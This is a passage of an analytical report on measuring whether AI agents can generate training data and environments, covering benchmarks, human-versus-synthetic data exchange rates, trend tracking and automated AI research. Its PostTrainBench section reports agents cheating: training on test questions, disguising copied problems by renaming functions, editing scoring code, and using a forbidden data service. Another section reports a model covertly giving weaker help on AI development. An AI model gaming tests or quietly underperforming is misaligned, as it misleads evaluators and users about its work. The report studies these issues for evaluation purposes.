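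An agent has more to build when it trains a model with reinforcement learning. *Agent^2 RL-Bench* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets six tasks at three levels of difficulty. At the simplest level, the agent trains a model on fixed material with a rule-based reward. At the hardest, the model acts in an environment while the agent's program collects its attempts and uses them to train the model further. The researchers tested five agent systems with six underlying models.

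On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, one agent raised the trained model's score from 5.97 to 93.28. The agent first trained the model on supervised examples, then used reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. On DeepSearchQA, which tests web research, the gain was 2.75 points, within the range of chance. On an interactive task, changing only the model that ran the agent could raise the improvement from almost nothing to 78 points. Under fixed budgets, agents usually got their best results from supervised training, and ALFWorld was the only task on which reinforcement learning produced the best final model.

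The agent also writes the training code in this benchmark, so a poor score may reflect a bug rather than bad data. The same is true of *PostTrainBench* (2026), which lets agents choose both the data and the training method. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a shorter version that scores agents by performance gap recovered. GPT-5.5 averaged 53.0 per cent, GLM-5.2 56.4 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 62.9. This version counts negative results as 0 and results above 100 as 100, so an agent that recovers half the gap on one task and does equal damage on another averages 25 per cent, not 0.

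### Can researchers judge data without training a student?

Training a student model on every dataset is expensive, so researchers would like to predict the result from the data alone. They can count duplicates, measure how varied the examples are, or have a model rate the answers. In AgoraBench, a combination of such properties explained only 32.5 per cent of the variation in performance gap recovered, though this was more than problem-solving scores explained.

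Miranda and colleagues did better, explaining 66.4 per cent of the variation in results they had held back. However, their 180 results included three repetitions for each generator and language. If they divided the results at random, most of the held-back results had a near-duplicate among those used to build the prediction. The figure may therefore overstate how well the method would work for a new generator or language.

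Variety can be an especially misleading measure of how useful data is for training. *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (Ashok and May, 2024) compared human-written and generated data for checking facts and answering questions about a text. In one fact-checking dataset, 20.3 per cent of the human-written claims were duplicates, compared with 5.5 per cent of the generated ones, yet models trained on the human-written claims performed better.

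A developer can use these measures to reject a dataset full of repetition or nonsense before paying to train a student. But they are little help in finding errors that look normal, such as confusing "father" with "uncle" in Kalamang.

### How many generated examples match a human one?

An exchange rate between generated and human data would show how much human work the generated data could replace, which performance gap recovered doesn't measure. Sevilla (2024), in *Some open questions of AI forecasting*, asks for a similar way to weigh data by quality, so that researchers could say how many words of Reddit are worth a given number of words of Wikipedia.

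In a hypothetical case, a student model scores 60 after training on 10,000 human examples, and an identical model needs 40,000 generated examples to reach the same score. The exchange rate is 4 to 1, so each generated example is worth a quarter of a human one. If a human example costs $1.30 and a generated one costs 1 cent, the human set costs $13,000 and the generated set costs $400, about 3% as much for the same score.

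The rate may differ at other scores. For example, the student might score 50 with either 2,500 human examples or 5,000 generated ones, a rate of only 2 to 1. If it scores 64 with 20,000 human examples but never exceeds 62 with generated data, no number of generated examples matches the larger human set. A single rate would not show that limit, so researchers need to plot the student's score against the amount of each kind of data.

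Ashok and May measured such rates with GPT-3.5 as the generator. They first trained students on generated sets of different sizes and fitted a curve:

score = a + b × log(number of generated examples)

They then added 200 human examples and used the curve to find how many more generated examples would have produced the same score. The table gives the median for four datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Generated examples that match 200 human ones | Generated examples per human one |
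|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Checking claims | 237 | 1.2 |
| ROPES | Applying a passage to a new situation | 6,006 | 30 |
| WANLI | Judging whether one statement follows from another | 16,905 | 85 |
| FairyTaleQA | Answering questions about stories | 36,901 | 185 |

Part of this variation comes from the shape of the curve, on which each doubling of the data adds the same number of points. Suppose 200 human examples raise the score as much as doubling the generated data. A developer who has 1,000 generated examples would need another 1,000 to get the same gain, a rate of 5 to 1. A developer who has 10,000 would need another 10,000, a rate of 50 to 1. The rate becomes very large when the curve is nearly flat. Ashok and May don't take the largest numbers literally, and suggest that human data may sometimes allow scores that generated data can't reach.

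The rate can also fall below 1 to 1. In *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025), student models trained on generated examples did better on every dataset than those trained on an equal number of original examples. This was probably because the generated examples had tidier formatting and good step-by-step reasoning, which the original answers lacked. A favourable rate may therefore mean that the human data were poor for training, even if their answers were correct.

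In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human-labelled and generated preference data by cost. They estimated that each human label cost $1.30, and each generated pair of responses labelled by a model cost 1 to 2 cents. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to be helpful in conversation and to summarise posts. Generated data produced most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars of spending, and then the gains levelled off. At every budget up to $1,000, models trained on generated data did at least as well as those trained on human-labelled data.

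At $13,000, the best human-labelled data overtook the generated data's best result in conversation for two of the three models, but it never did so in summarising. Small amounts of human-labelled data made one Qwen model worse. Its summaries beat the reference 41 per cent of the time before training, 20 per cent after $300 of data and 52 per cent after $13,000. Mixing the two sources usually gave worse results than the better source alone, whereas Ashok and May found that adding just 125 human examples to a generated set helped.

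The studies differ in what they count as human data and in how they test students. Ashok and May used questions and claims that people had written, and scored answers against human references. Banerjee and colleagues used human judgements and had a language model decide which responses were better. This may favour students trained on a language model's preferences. Their two human reviewers agreed with the language model about as often as with each other, but they checked only 50 comparisons per task.

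Measuring an exchange rate also requires enough human data to train the comparison student, and a new domain doesn't have that much. Researchers could instead choose a well-documented domain, hide most of its data and ask a generator to replace what they hid. But the generator may have seen the hidden data during pretraining. Ashok and May could rule this out for GPT-3.5 on only two of their eight datasets. A test in an invented language would avoid this problem if researchers created the language after the generator's training ended.

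## How could the ability be tracked from year to year?

AgoraBench and Polyglot Teachers were published 16 months apart, but their results can't show a trend because they used different student models, tests and tasks. To see a trend, researchers would have to repeat one test with new generators and keep everything else the same. The nearest series is PostTrainBench, which tests whether AI agents can carry out post-training by themselves.

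### Ten hours to train a small model

*PostTrainBench* gives an agent a small base model, a benchmark on which to improve it, one Nvidia H100 data-centre chip, internet access and ten hours. The agent gets no training data or starter code, so it has to find or make data. A full evaluation takes 28 runs, one for each pairing of four base models with seven benchmarks. The leading agents each went through the full evaluation three times.

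In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach a Gemma base model to write short Python functions. The agent searched for a public set of coding exercises, wrote a filter to remove anything that resembled the test, and began training on 203,178 examples. The training timed out after almost six hours, when it was 38 per cent complete. The agent then cut the set to 20,000 examples and fixed a missing configuration file, and the Gemma model scored 28.7 per cent on the test. A last round with 30,000 examples raised this to 37.3 per cent. Using Claude cost $4.62. The published summary of the run includes no step in which the agent wrote its own training examples.

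The headline score is a weighted average of the seven benchmarks. Each benchmark's weight is proportional to

1 / (official model's score − untrained model's score)

The official models are the versions of the same four base models that their developers post-trained. On this scale the untrained models average 7.5 and the official ones 51.1. The weighting has a convenient consequence. If the headline score is converted into a share of the gap,

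(agent's score − 7.5) / (51.1 − 7.5)

the result is the plain average of the shares that the agent closed on the seven benchmarks. Each benchmark therefore counts equally.

The table breaks down the result for Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in the March 2026 paper. The second column of scores is for untrained models given a few worked examples in their prompts.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Untrained, with examples | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official | Share of gap closed |
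|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 | 89% |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 | 61% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 | 31% |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 | 28% |
| Python functions | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 | 20% |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 | 12% |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 | 9% |

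The average share is 36 per cent, but function calling and science account for three-fifths of it. The science questions are multiple choice, and guessing would score 25 per cent. The untrained models scored far below that because they often did not answer in the required format. Most of the gain in science could therefore come from teaching the models the format rather than any science.

*To Train or To Game* (2026), a critical blog post, points out that untrained models score 18.1 overall with better prompting, which makes the agents' results much less impressive. The breakdown supports this criticism, since Opus 4.6's lead over prompting comes entirely from function calling. On the other six benchmarks combined, it did slightly worse than prompting with a few worked examples.

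However, agents can do very well on a narrow target. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one Gemma model to score 89 per cent on function calling, compared with 67 per cent for Google's official version. The agent only had to improve that one score, whereas Google used far more computing power to train its model to do many things.

### Do the scores form a trend?

Scores for Anthropic's models rose quickly. The table shows the share of the gap measured from two starting points, 7.5 for the untrained models alone and 18.1 for the same models with worked examples.

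| Agent's model | Date | Score | Share of gap from 7.5 | Share of gap from 18.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 9.9 | 6% | −25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 17.1 | 22% | −3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 23.2 | 36% | 15% |

The leaderboard kept changing after the paper appeared. Claude Opus 4.7 took first place in April, according to the *PostTrainBench* site. In June, Mowshowitz reported in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model* (2026) that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. Secondhand reports put the leading score at 28.6 and later, by June, at 37.2. If the June score is right, the best agent had closed 68 per cent of the gap measured from 7.5, or 58 per cent measured from 18.1.

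The choice of models makes this progress look faster than it is. Anthropic's Sonnet models are smaller than its Opus models, so the gain from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 partly reflects a change of size. Sonnet 4.6 is a fairer comparison with Sonnet 4.5, and it scored 16.4, or 20 per cent of the gap. OpenAI's models hardly improved over four versions: GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7, GPT-5.2 scored 21.4, GPT-5.3 Codex scored 17.8 and GPT-5.4 scored 20.2.

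The software around the model also greatly affects its score. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7 with OpenAI's own agent software but 7.7 with an open-source alternative. That gap is almost as large as the one between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Epoch AI, which republishes the *PostTrainBench* scores, therefore records the software used in each run.

Many agents stopped well before their ten hours were over, so the leaderboard later added runs in which a person told the agent to continue each time it stopped. These runs are useful for studying what a model can do with more prompting, but they should be tracked separately from runs without help.

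### Finding data, copying models and breaking rules

Even a consistent rise on PostTrainBench wouldn't necessarily mean that agents had become better at generating data. They mostly trained on existing public datasets, although Opus 4.5 did write some examples for the health benchmark, such as a patient complaining of several days of headaches. As public datasets improve, an agent can score higher without any improvement in its own abilities.

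Agents can also copy stronger models. The rules forbid an agent to submit or fine-tune someone else's trained model, or to use OpenAI's paid service to write training data, but they allow it to download and run other models. An agent could have a strong public model write thousands of answers and then train the small model on them, which is a form of distillation. *PostTrainBench* predicts that agents will probably need distillation, reinforcement learning or new methods to approach the official models. A large rise in the scores could therefore come from better distillation, especially as public models improve each year.

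Each run also aims at one known test. The agent can run the test as often as it likes, and some agents used it to decide what data to write. Opus 4.6 looked up which function-calling questions its student had failed and generated examples aimed at those failures. Kimi K2.5 read the health benchmark's files to learn its themes and scoring criteria, then wrote training data to match. Both are skilful ways to generate data for a test, but the resulting student may be no better at the wider task.

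Some agents cheated. MiniMax M2.5 trained on all 448 questions of the science benchmark, repeated ten times. Opus 4.6 copied Python test problems and changed the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early in one run that it was not allowed to use OpenAI's service to generate data, but did so more than four hours later, after several failed training attempts. The researchers think the rule had probably dropped out of the agent's context.

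A judge model checks for such violations, and any run it flags receives the untrained model's score. This protects the leaderboard, but it means that scores reflect both skill and obedience to the rules. In 84 runs, the judge flagged Opus 4.6 twelve times. Eight of those flags were on Python functions, where it had only 12 runs. If each flag was for a separate run, two-thirds of its attempts on that benchmark were scored as if it had done no training. A later model could therefore score higher without producing better data, either by cheating less or by hiding its cheating better.

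The researchers have changed the test as they found problems. They rewrote the instructions after early agents altered the scoring code and submitted ready-made models. In March 2026 they repeated runs in which agents had edited the template that formats questions for the student. These fixes made the scores more accurate, but each one also makes it harder to compare results across versions.

### Was Fable 5 deliberately held back?

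Mowshowitz noticed that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 did poorly on PostTrainBench despite being among the strongest models on other tests, and he didn't know why. One possible explanation is that Anthropic had limited Fable 5's ability to do AI research.

Anthropic imposed such a limit on Claude Fable 5. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the model initially gave weaker help with some frontier AI development without telling the user. Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Researchers objected that a tool should either do what it was asked or tell them it wouldn't, and within a day the company apologised and promised to make the limit visible.

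The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the replacement, a classifier that flags requests about work such as building pretraining pipelines or designing AI chips. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. Other classifiers cover distillation attempts, cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.

These limits could have lowered Fable 5's score. Post-training a model might trigger the classifiers for AI development or distillation, and writing training data for the science benchmark could trigger the ones for biology and chemistry. But the limits are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Anthropic aimed them at large-scale development, not at fine-tuning small models. Falling back to Opus 4.8 should also have done little harm, since that model was near the top of the leaderboard. GPT-5.5, which comes from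 a different company and wasn't subject to these limits, also did poorly.

Other testers had similar trouble. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Fable 5's accuracy on one set of graduate-level science questions was 93.18 per cent when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, and 55.56 per cent when refusals counted as failures. Claude Code recorded the switches between models in a separate log, so testers who looked only at the answers could easily miss them.

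Anyone tracking a trend needs to record which model answered each request. They should also keep separate series for the model's full ability and for the service that customers receive. If a developer tightened its safeguards without changing the model, the second series would fall while the first stayed level.

### A cleaner yearly test

A better test would give every agent the same saved copy of the internet and the same list of models it may use as teachers. The saved copy would solve a problem that arose with Senior SWE-bench, a test of software engineering. Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* reports that agents repeatedly copied fixes from newer releases of the software they were supposed to repair, and that the test's makers removed five tasks from the score.

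Running old and new agents on old and new copies of the internet would show how much the agents and the copies each contribute to the score. In this invented example, the scores are percentages of the gap closed.

| | 2026 copy of the internet | 2027 copy of the internet |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 agent | 30 | 38 |
| 2027 agent | 44 | 55 |

A live leaderboard would show a 25-point rise, from 30 to 55. The old agent gains 8 points just from using the newer internet, and the new agent scores 14 points higher than the old one when both use the 2026 copy. The remaining 3 points come from the new agent making better use of the new material.

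Even this comparison isn't entirely fair, because the new agent may have learned the newer material during training, and limiting it to a saved copy of the internet doesn't remove that knowledge. The test therefore needs domains that didn't exist when the agents were trained, such as a newly invented language.

The researchers would give each agent deliberately poor seed data. Besides mistranslating some sentences, they could garble part of the text and leave out a whole subject such as medicine, then see which kinds of fault the agent repaired. They would train one student model on the filtered seed data and another on clean data. The agent's score would be the share of the performance gap between these two that a student trained on the agent's data closed. Filtering alone would then score zero, and copying a public model would help little because no public model could use the language.

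The agent would get a small practice test, but not the final one. It would submit only one dataset, and the researchers would train the student on it with a fixed recipe. The final test should cover several uses of the language, such as translation, conversation and questions about grammar, so that an agent can't succeed by preparing for one format.

One invented language would not be enough, since an agent might happen to suit it. Suppose the yearly improvement differs between domains with a standard deviation of 15 points. To detect an average improvement of 5 points at twice the standard error, the researchers would need

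(15 / 2.5)² = 36 domains

The gains on PostTrainBench's seven benchmarks range from 9 to 89 per cent of the gap. Thirty-six domains would be expensive, but programs could generate many of the grammars and vocabularies. The researchers could also use small student models, though they should check some results on larger ones, because a generator that suits one student may not suit another.

People should attempt the same task with the same seed data, computing power and saved copy of the internet. The official models on PostTrainBench are a poor human baseline because their developers used far more computing power and had much broader goals. Suppose skilled people closed 20 per cent of the gap after 5 hours of work, 35 per cent after 20 hours and 50 per cent after 80 hours. Each doubling of their time would then add 7.5 points, and an agent that closed 42.5 per cent would match about 40 hours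 of human work. At $100 an hour, that work would cost $4,000, which could be compared with the agent's bill. "Matches 40 hours of expert work" is also easier to understand than "closes 42.5 per cent of the gap", and it depends less on how good the clean data are.

### Adjusting for a new set of domains

The test domains must be replaced over time, because later models may train on an invented language once the researchers publish it, and even secret domains may leak. A new set may be easier or harder than the old one, so the researchers also need to run some of the old agents, called anchors, on the new set.

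Suppose three anchors closed 12, 20 and 28 per cent of the gap on the old domains, and 18, 27 and 36 per cent on the new ones. The anchors themselves did not change, so the new domains must be easier, by an average of 7 points. If a new agent closes 45 per cent of the gap on the new domains, subtracting 7 gives 38, which is 10 points above the best old result of 28. Without the correction, the rise would appear to be 17 points.

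The real improvement may be even smaller. The anchors gained 6, 7 and 8 points, so better agents seem to benefit more from the easier domains. If that pattern continues, an agent that scores 36 on the old scale would gain 9 points and score 45 on the new one. The real improvement would be 8 points, less than half of the apparent 17. The pattern might not continue beyond the range of the anchors, so the researchers should include the strongest old agents they can among the anchors.

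Anchor scores also have random errors. If every score has a standard error of 2 points, the average change for three anchors has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Linking five new editions in a row would increase this to about 3.7 points if the errors are independent. The researchers could limit the build-up by keeping a small, fixed set of secret domains and using it only to check the links.

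Old agents can serve as anchors only if they remain available. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 soon after its release, and a company can change the safeguards around a model without changing its name. At least some anchors should therefore be open models, so that researchers can store their parameters along with the exact agent software. GLM-5.2 would be a good choice because it is open and strong. Closed models can still be tested in each edition, but a trend based only on them may become impossible to check.

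### How large an environment can a model build?

A yearly test of datasets would not cover training environments, which take more work to build and have more ways to fail. One way to track progress here is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates time horizons for software tasks by timing skilled people, testing models on the same tasks and fitting a curve. A simple version of the curve is

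chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon at 50 per cent reliability (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 0.86, the model's horizon at 80 per cent reliability is a fifth of h.

In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (September 2025), Ryan Greenblatt thought that better training environments were unlikely to make AI progress faster than the existing trend. Some people had argued that developers had so far trained on very poor environments because good ones were hard to obtain quickly, and that performance would leap once they got them. Greenblatt thought this might change if models could build good environments themselves, but he guessed that they would need a time horizon of about 24 hours at 80 per cent reliability, which he expected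 in about three years.

This guess roughly continues the trend. METR had recently estimated that GPT-5's time horizon at 80 per cent reliability was a little under half an hour. Going from half an hour to 24 hours in three years takes 5.6 doublings, or one every 6.4 months. METR's original study found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though at 50 per cent reliability.

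The guess can also be tested along the way. At a steady pace, the 80 per cent horizon should be about two and a half hours in December 2026 and about nine hours by the end of 2027. A much higher figure would suggest that Greenblatt's date is too late. METR moved to a new version of its measurements, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026, so the estimates compared, for GPT-5 and newer models, should all come from the same version. Such measurements are becoming harder to make because, as Lambert notes in a course on post-training, measuring leading models now means running hours-long expert tasks many times.

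A 24-hour horizon at 80 per cent reliability may also be more than a model needs. If a failed environment is easy to detect, a developer can discard it and try again. If each attempt costs $20, a working environment costs $40 on average with a model that succeeds half the time and $25 with one that succeeds 80 per cent of the time. That $15 difference is small compared with the cost of 24 hours of skilled work. On the curve above, models would reach a 24-hour horizon at 50 per cent reliability 2.3 doublings before they reached it at 80 per cent, or about 15 months earlier at the pace implied by Greenblatt's guess.

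In Cai, Saeidi and Behl's experiment, GPT-5 built hundreds of working machine-learning tasks even though its time horizon was far below 24 hours. But faulty tasks can be discarded only if someone can find the faults, so the model's reliability matters much more for faults that a test run can't detect, such as a grader that accepts an empty file.

METR's software tasks also may not predict how well models build environments. To measure this directly, each agent would build its own version of environments that people have already built, working from their specifications. These could include a small coding task that took two hours to build, a booking site that took 32 hours and an imitation of an accounting system that took 128 hours. Independent reviewers would test the grader in each agent's version with several correct solutions and deliberate attempts to cheat.

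Suppose an agent's environments passed this review for 90 per cent of the two-hour specifications, 75 per cent of the eight-hour ones, 40 per cent of the 32-hour ones and 15 per cent of the 128-hour ones. Its horizon for building environments would be about 5 hours at 80 per cent reliability and 22 hours at 50 per cent. Repeating the test with new specifications and old anchors would show whether that horizon was growing. The researchers should also train a student in some of the environments, because a student can still learn little from a technically sound environment.

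### What do developers still pay people to make?

Developers' spending is also evidence, because they have a strong incentive to stop paying people for work that models can do just as well. A lasting fall in the human work needed for each dataset or environment would suggest that models had taken over some of it. Unlike a benchmark, this measure covers the domains that developers care about.

Total spending would be a misleading measure, however. Suppose a developer buys 1,000 environments in one year, each requiring 40 hours of human work at $50 an hour, for a total of $2 million. The next year, models do most of the building and each environment needs only 12 hours of human work, so the developer buys 5,000 of them for $3 million. Total spending has risen by half, even though the cost of human work per environment has fallen by 70 per cent.

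The price of an environment is also hard to interpret, because environments vary widely in size. Barber and Denain note that one imitation of a spreadsheet program might support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment more commonly contains one. A shift in demand from coding to office work could raise the average price per environment while lowering the price per task.

Longer tasks can push prices up too, because developers use more computing power on them. Suppose a developer has a model attempt each task 640 times during training, and processing a million tokens costs $2. The computing would cost $64 for a task that takes 50,000 tokens per attempt, and $1,280 for one that takes a million. If the developer were willing to pay a tenth of the computing cost for the task itself, it would pay about $6 for the short task and $128 for the long one. The price would rise twentyfold even if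 models had become no worse at building tasks.

Researchers could ask suppliers each year for quotes on the same set of training data, much as economists price the same basket of goods each year. The set might include 100 graded spreadsheet tasks, 1,000 medical preference labels and 500 corrected translations in a language with little text. Researchers would ask for the human hours as well as the price, because the price also changes with wages and suppliers' profits. They would also have to inspect the data, since a supplier could cut its hours by having a model do the work badly.

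The fixed basket would miss new kinds of work. People may stop writing routine coding tasks and start designing month-long research projects that no model can grade. That would be progress in automation, though people might be as busy as before. The series should therefore also track whether people are writing examples, building software, checking graders, or deciding which tasks are worth making. Barber and Denain's interviews with 18 people in the industry could be a starting point if someone asked similar people the same questions each year. Eighteen people are too few for precise percentages, but they may be enough to notice when model-made environments become normal.

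Developers could supply much better figures. Anthropic says it trained Fable 5 on public data, private data and synthetic data from other models, and that it hires people through outside platforms to choose between responses, evaluate safety and test for weaknesses. Its description of the training data gives no amounts for these sources. Yearly figures for human hours and accepted examples, broken down by domain and training stage, would show where models were replacing human work and where developers were still paying for it.

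## How does data generation affect the automation of AI research?

Automating AI research means using AI to do parts of the research and development that produces AI. Making training data is one of those parts, so a model that became very good at it could speed up work on its own successors. The size of the speedup depends on how much of AI research is data work and on whether the improved models make even better data.

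### Where data work fits

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. It puts generating and collecting datasets in the design stage, alongside writing and debugging code. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) similarly classes generating datasets and building simulated environments as engineers' work rather than scientists'. It reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025.

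Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for Epoch AI's *Automation of AI R&D*. He put creating a dataset among the tasks that are easier to automate, but found it unclear whether AI could take over improving an existing one. GPT-4o later showed a similar split in AgoraBench, where it was better at generating new data than at improving existing data.

Owen also points out that research on datasets involves the whole research cycle. Someone has to decide what data a model lacks, generate it, train a student model on it, and work out why the student's score changed. A model that only writes the examples automates just one of these steps.

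None of these sources estimates what share of AI research is data work. One of Owen's interviewees said that creating and curating datasets took significant effort, yet none of the AI evaluations that Owen showed him tested it. Curation-Bench and RSIBench-Data have since begun to do so. Another interviewee expected an agent that could run well-defined experiments to automate 60 per cent of his time, but he didn't say how much of that time went on data.

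Greenblatt gives a rough estimate of spending rather than effort. In 2025 he thought AI companies might reasonably spend a twentieth of their budgets on training environments, which could easily come to a billion dollars, enough for a million environments at $1,000 each. But this is a guess about what companies might be willing to spend, and it leaves out every other kind of data.

### If data work became ten times faster

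Without a real estimate, an invented one can still show how the arithmetic works. If data work takes up a share s of the effort and becomes x times as fast, then

speed of the whole = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/x)

Suppose data work takes 30 per cent of the time in an AI research project and becomes ten times as fast. It then takes 3 per cent of the original time, while the other work still takes 70 per cent. The project therefore takes 73 per cent of its original time, which makes it 1.37 times as fast. Even if data work took no time, the project would be only 1.43 times as fast. These figures follow from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science for calculating how much a whole system speeds up when one part of it does.

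| Share of effort that is data work | Data work twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.50 |

Data work's share of research effort also grows as AI takes over other work, which makes automating data work more valuable. If everything except data work became ten times as fast, research as a whole would become 2.7 times as fast, and data work would grow from 30 to 81 per cent of the remaining effort. This may already be happening, because AI is taking over coding first. Chan and colleagues report that AI was generating half of Google's new code by early 2026.

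Computing power can also be a bottleneck, as three of Owen's interviewees warned. Greenblatt suggests that a developer could reasonably spend about as much on building an environment as on the computing to train a model in it. He put the computing cost at $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task. If the two costs were equal, free environments would allow twice as much training on the same budget. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation that published Greenblatt's post, thought his computing figure was 10 to 100 times too low. If computing cost ten times as much as the environment, free environments would allow only 10 per cent more training.

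A more basic limitation of the formula is that it treats the amount of data work as fixed, while people who can make data faster may make much more of it. An employee of a leading AI company told the CSET workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, far more than he could have built by himself. The benefit in his case is a better-trained model, which the formula doesn't count.

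### Better models, better data

A better-trained model might in turn make better data, and so on. The simplest way to describe this loop is to say that each round's gain is k times the last. If the first round improves the model by 10 points and k is 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total never passes 20. In general, when k is below 1, the total approaches

first gain / (1 − k)

When k is 1, every round adds another 10 points, and when k is above 1, each round adds more than the last. The points have to be on a scale with no maximum, because a score out of 100 would eventually stop rising for any value of k.

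| k | Total after 2 rounds | After 5 rounds | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 | 19.4 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 41.0 | 100 |
| 1 | 20 | 50 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 21 | 61.1 | No limit |

After two rounds, a loop that will eventually stop is only 2 points behind one that will speed up, a difference that measurement error can easily hide. Suppose the first two gains are 10 and 8 points, which suggests that k is 0.8. If each of the three scores used to calculate those gains has a standard error of 2 points, the standard error of k is about 0.44, so the true value could easily be on either side of 1.

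In reality, k would also change over time. It might fall as the easy improvements ran out, or rise when a model became able to do something new, such as write reliable graders. Even with k above 1, a shortage of chips or of outside information could stop the loop. If k were exactly 1, progress would be steady rather than explosive, unless the rounds became shorter.

The ratio k is the product of two factors. The first is how much a model's data improve when the model improves, and the second is how much the next model gains from better data. If a 10-point improvement in one model raised the quality of its data by 4 units, and each unit was worth 2 points to the next model, the next model would gain 8 points and k would be 0.8. A loop can therefore fail because either factor is too small.

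Evidence is mixed on whether better models generate better training data. In AgoraBench, better problem solvers didn't reliably make better data, but training did seem to improve the choices of a model that set its own robot puzzles. Whether the generated data then improves models depends heavily on having a checker, because without one, training on the data can make performance worse.

### Ten alignment failures

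*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is the largest experiment of this kind on automated AI research, and it focuses on safety. It had agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. These included deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong).

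Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure at the same time. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, built the data and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. The agents shared their findings and kept trying for up to 48 hours. They were not allowed to train on benchmark questions or on answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

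For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. On deception, according to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20 per cent for human researchers. However, the 28 humans had up to eight hours to develop each idea and couldn't test and revise it, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for the value of repeated trials than for better judgement by the agents.

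In one sense, nearly everything the agents did involved data work. Of their 1,601 methods, 94 per cent used data from templates or programs, 88 per cent used public datasets, and 74 per cent used text that the target model had written. A common technique was to write two examples that differed in only one respect, such as whether the user was pressing for a particular answer.

But better data doesn't seem to have been the main source of the improvement. Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy experiment with limits on what the agents could change.

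| What the agents could change | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| The choice of public data, used as found | 6.0% |
| Any data, including data they generated | 4.5% |
| Any data, plus a training term that compares the model with a frozen copy of itself | 18.7% |
| Data and training method without these limits | 26.4% |

Agents that could choose only their data, and trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, got about a sixth as far as agents that could change everything. The best methods combined new training techniques with data made to suit them, so data work didn't necessarily contribute a sixth of the full result. A run with free choice of training method but only ready-made data would have helped to separate the two effects, but there wasn't one. The scoring also made the data-only agents look worse, because it used a geometric mean, which one weak benchmark can pull close to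 zero. These agents closed 37 per cent of the gap on one benchmark but only 1 per cent on another. Each row also comes from a single run on a single failure, so the difference between 6.0 and 4.5 per cent means little.

More data didn't generally help either. For most failures, the higher-scoring methods used no more examples than the others. Typical training sets ranged from about 300 examples for social bias to 2,800 for hallucination.

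In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet undergone most of Anthropic's safety training. Sonnet could create training data but not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 datasets, and the best one had only about 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the released version of Opus 4.8.

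This is the better evidence that automated data work can matter in real AI development. Still, Sonnet was working directly towards a high score on that audit, while Anthropic's training had many other aims. Sonnet also built on an earlier round of supervised training that included data relevant to safety.

The experiment completes only part of a feedback loop. It shows that a model can assemble useful data for a slightly stronger model, but nobody tested whether the improved Opus then made better data than before. There is little reason to expect that it did, since a more honest model isn't necessarily a better researcher.

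Some longer runs did show diminishing returns. Chen and colleagues had twelve agents work for a week on each of two larger models to reduce ten failures at once. On one model, the score reached 20.2 by the end of the first day and 38.7 on the third, then didn't improve in the remaining 80 hours. However, the agents used the same version of Claude and worked on the same problem all week, so the slowdown doesn't show what happens when the researcher improves too, which is what k depends on.

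### Gradual or explosive?

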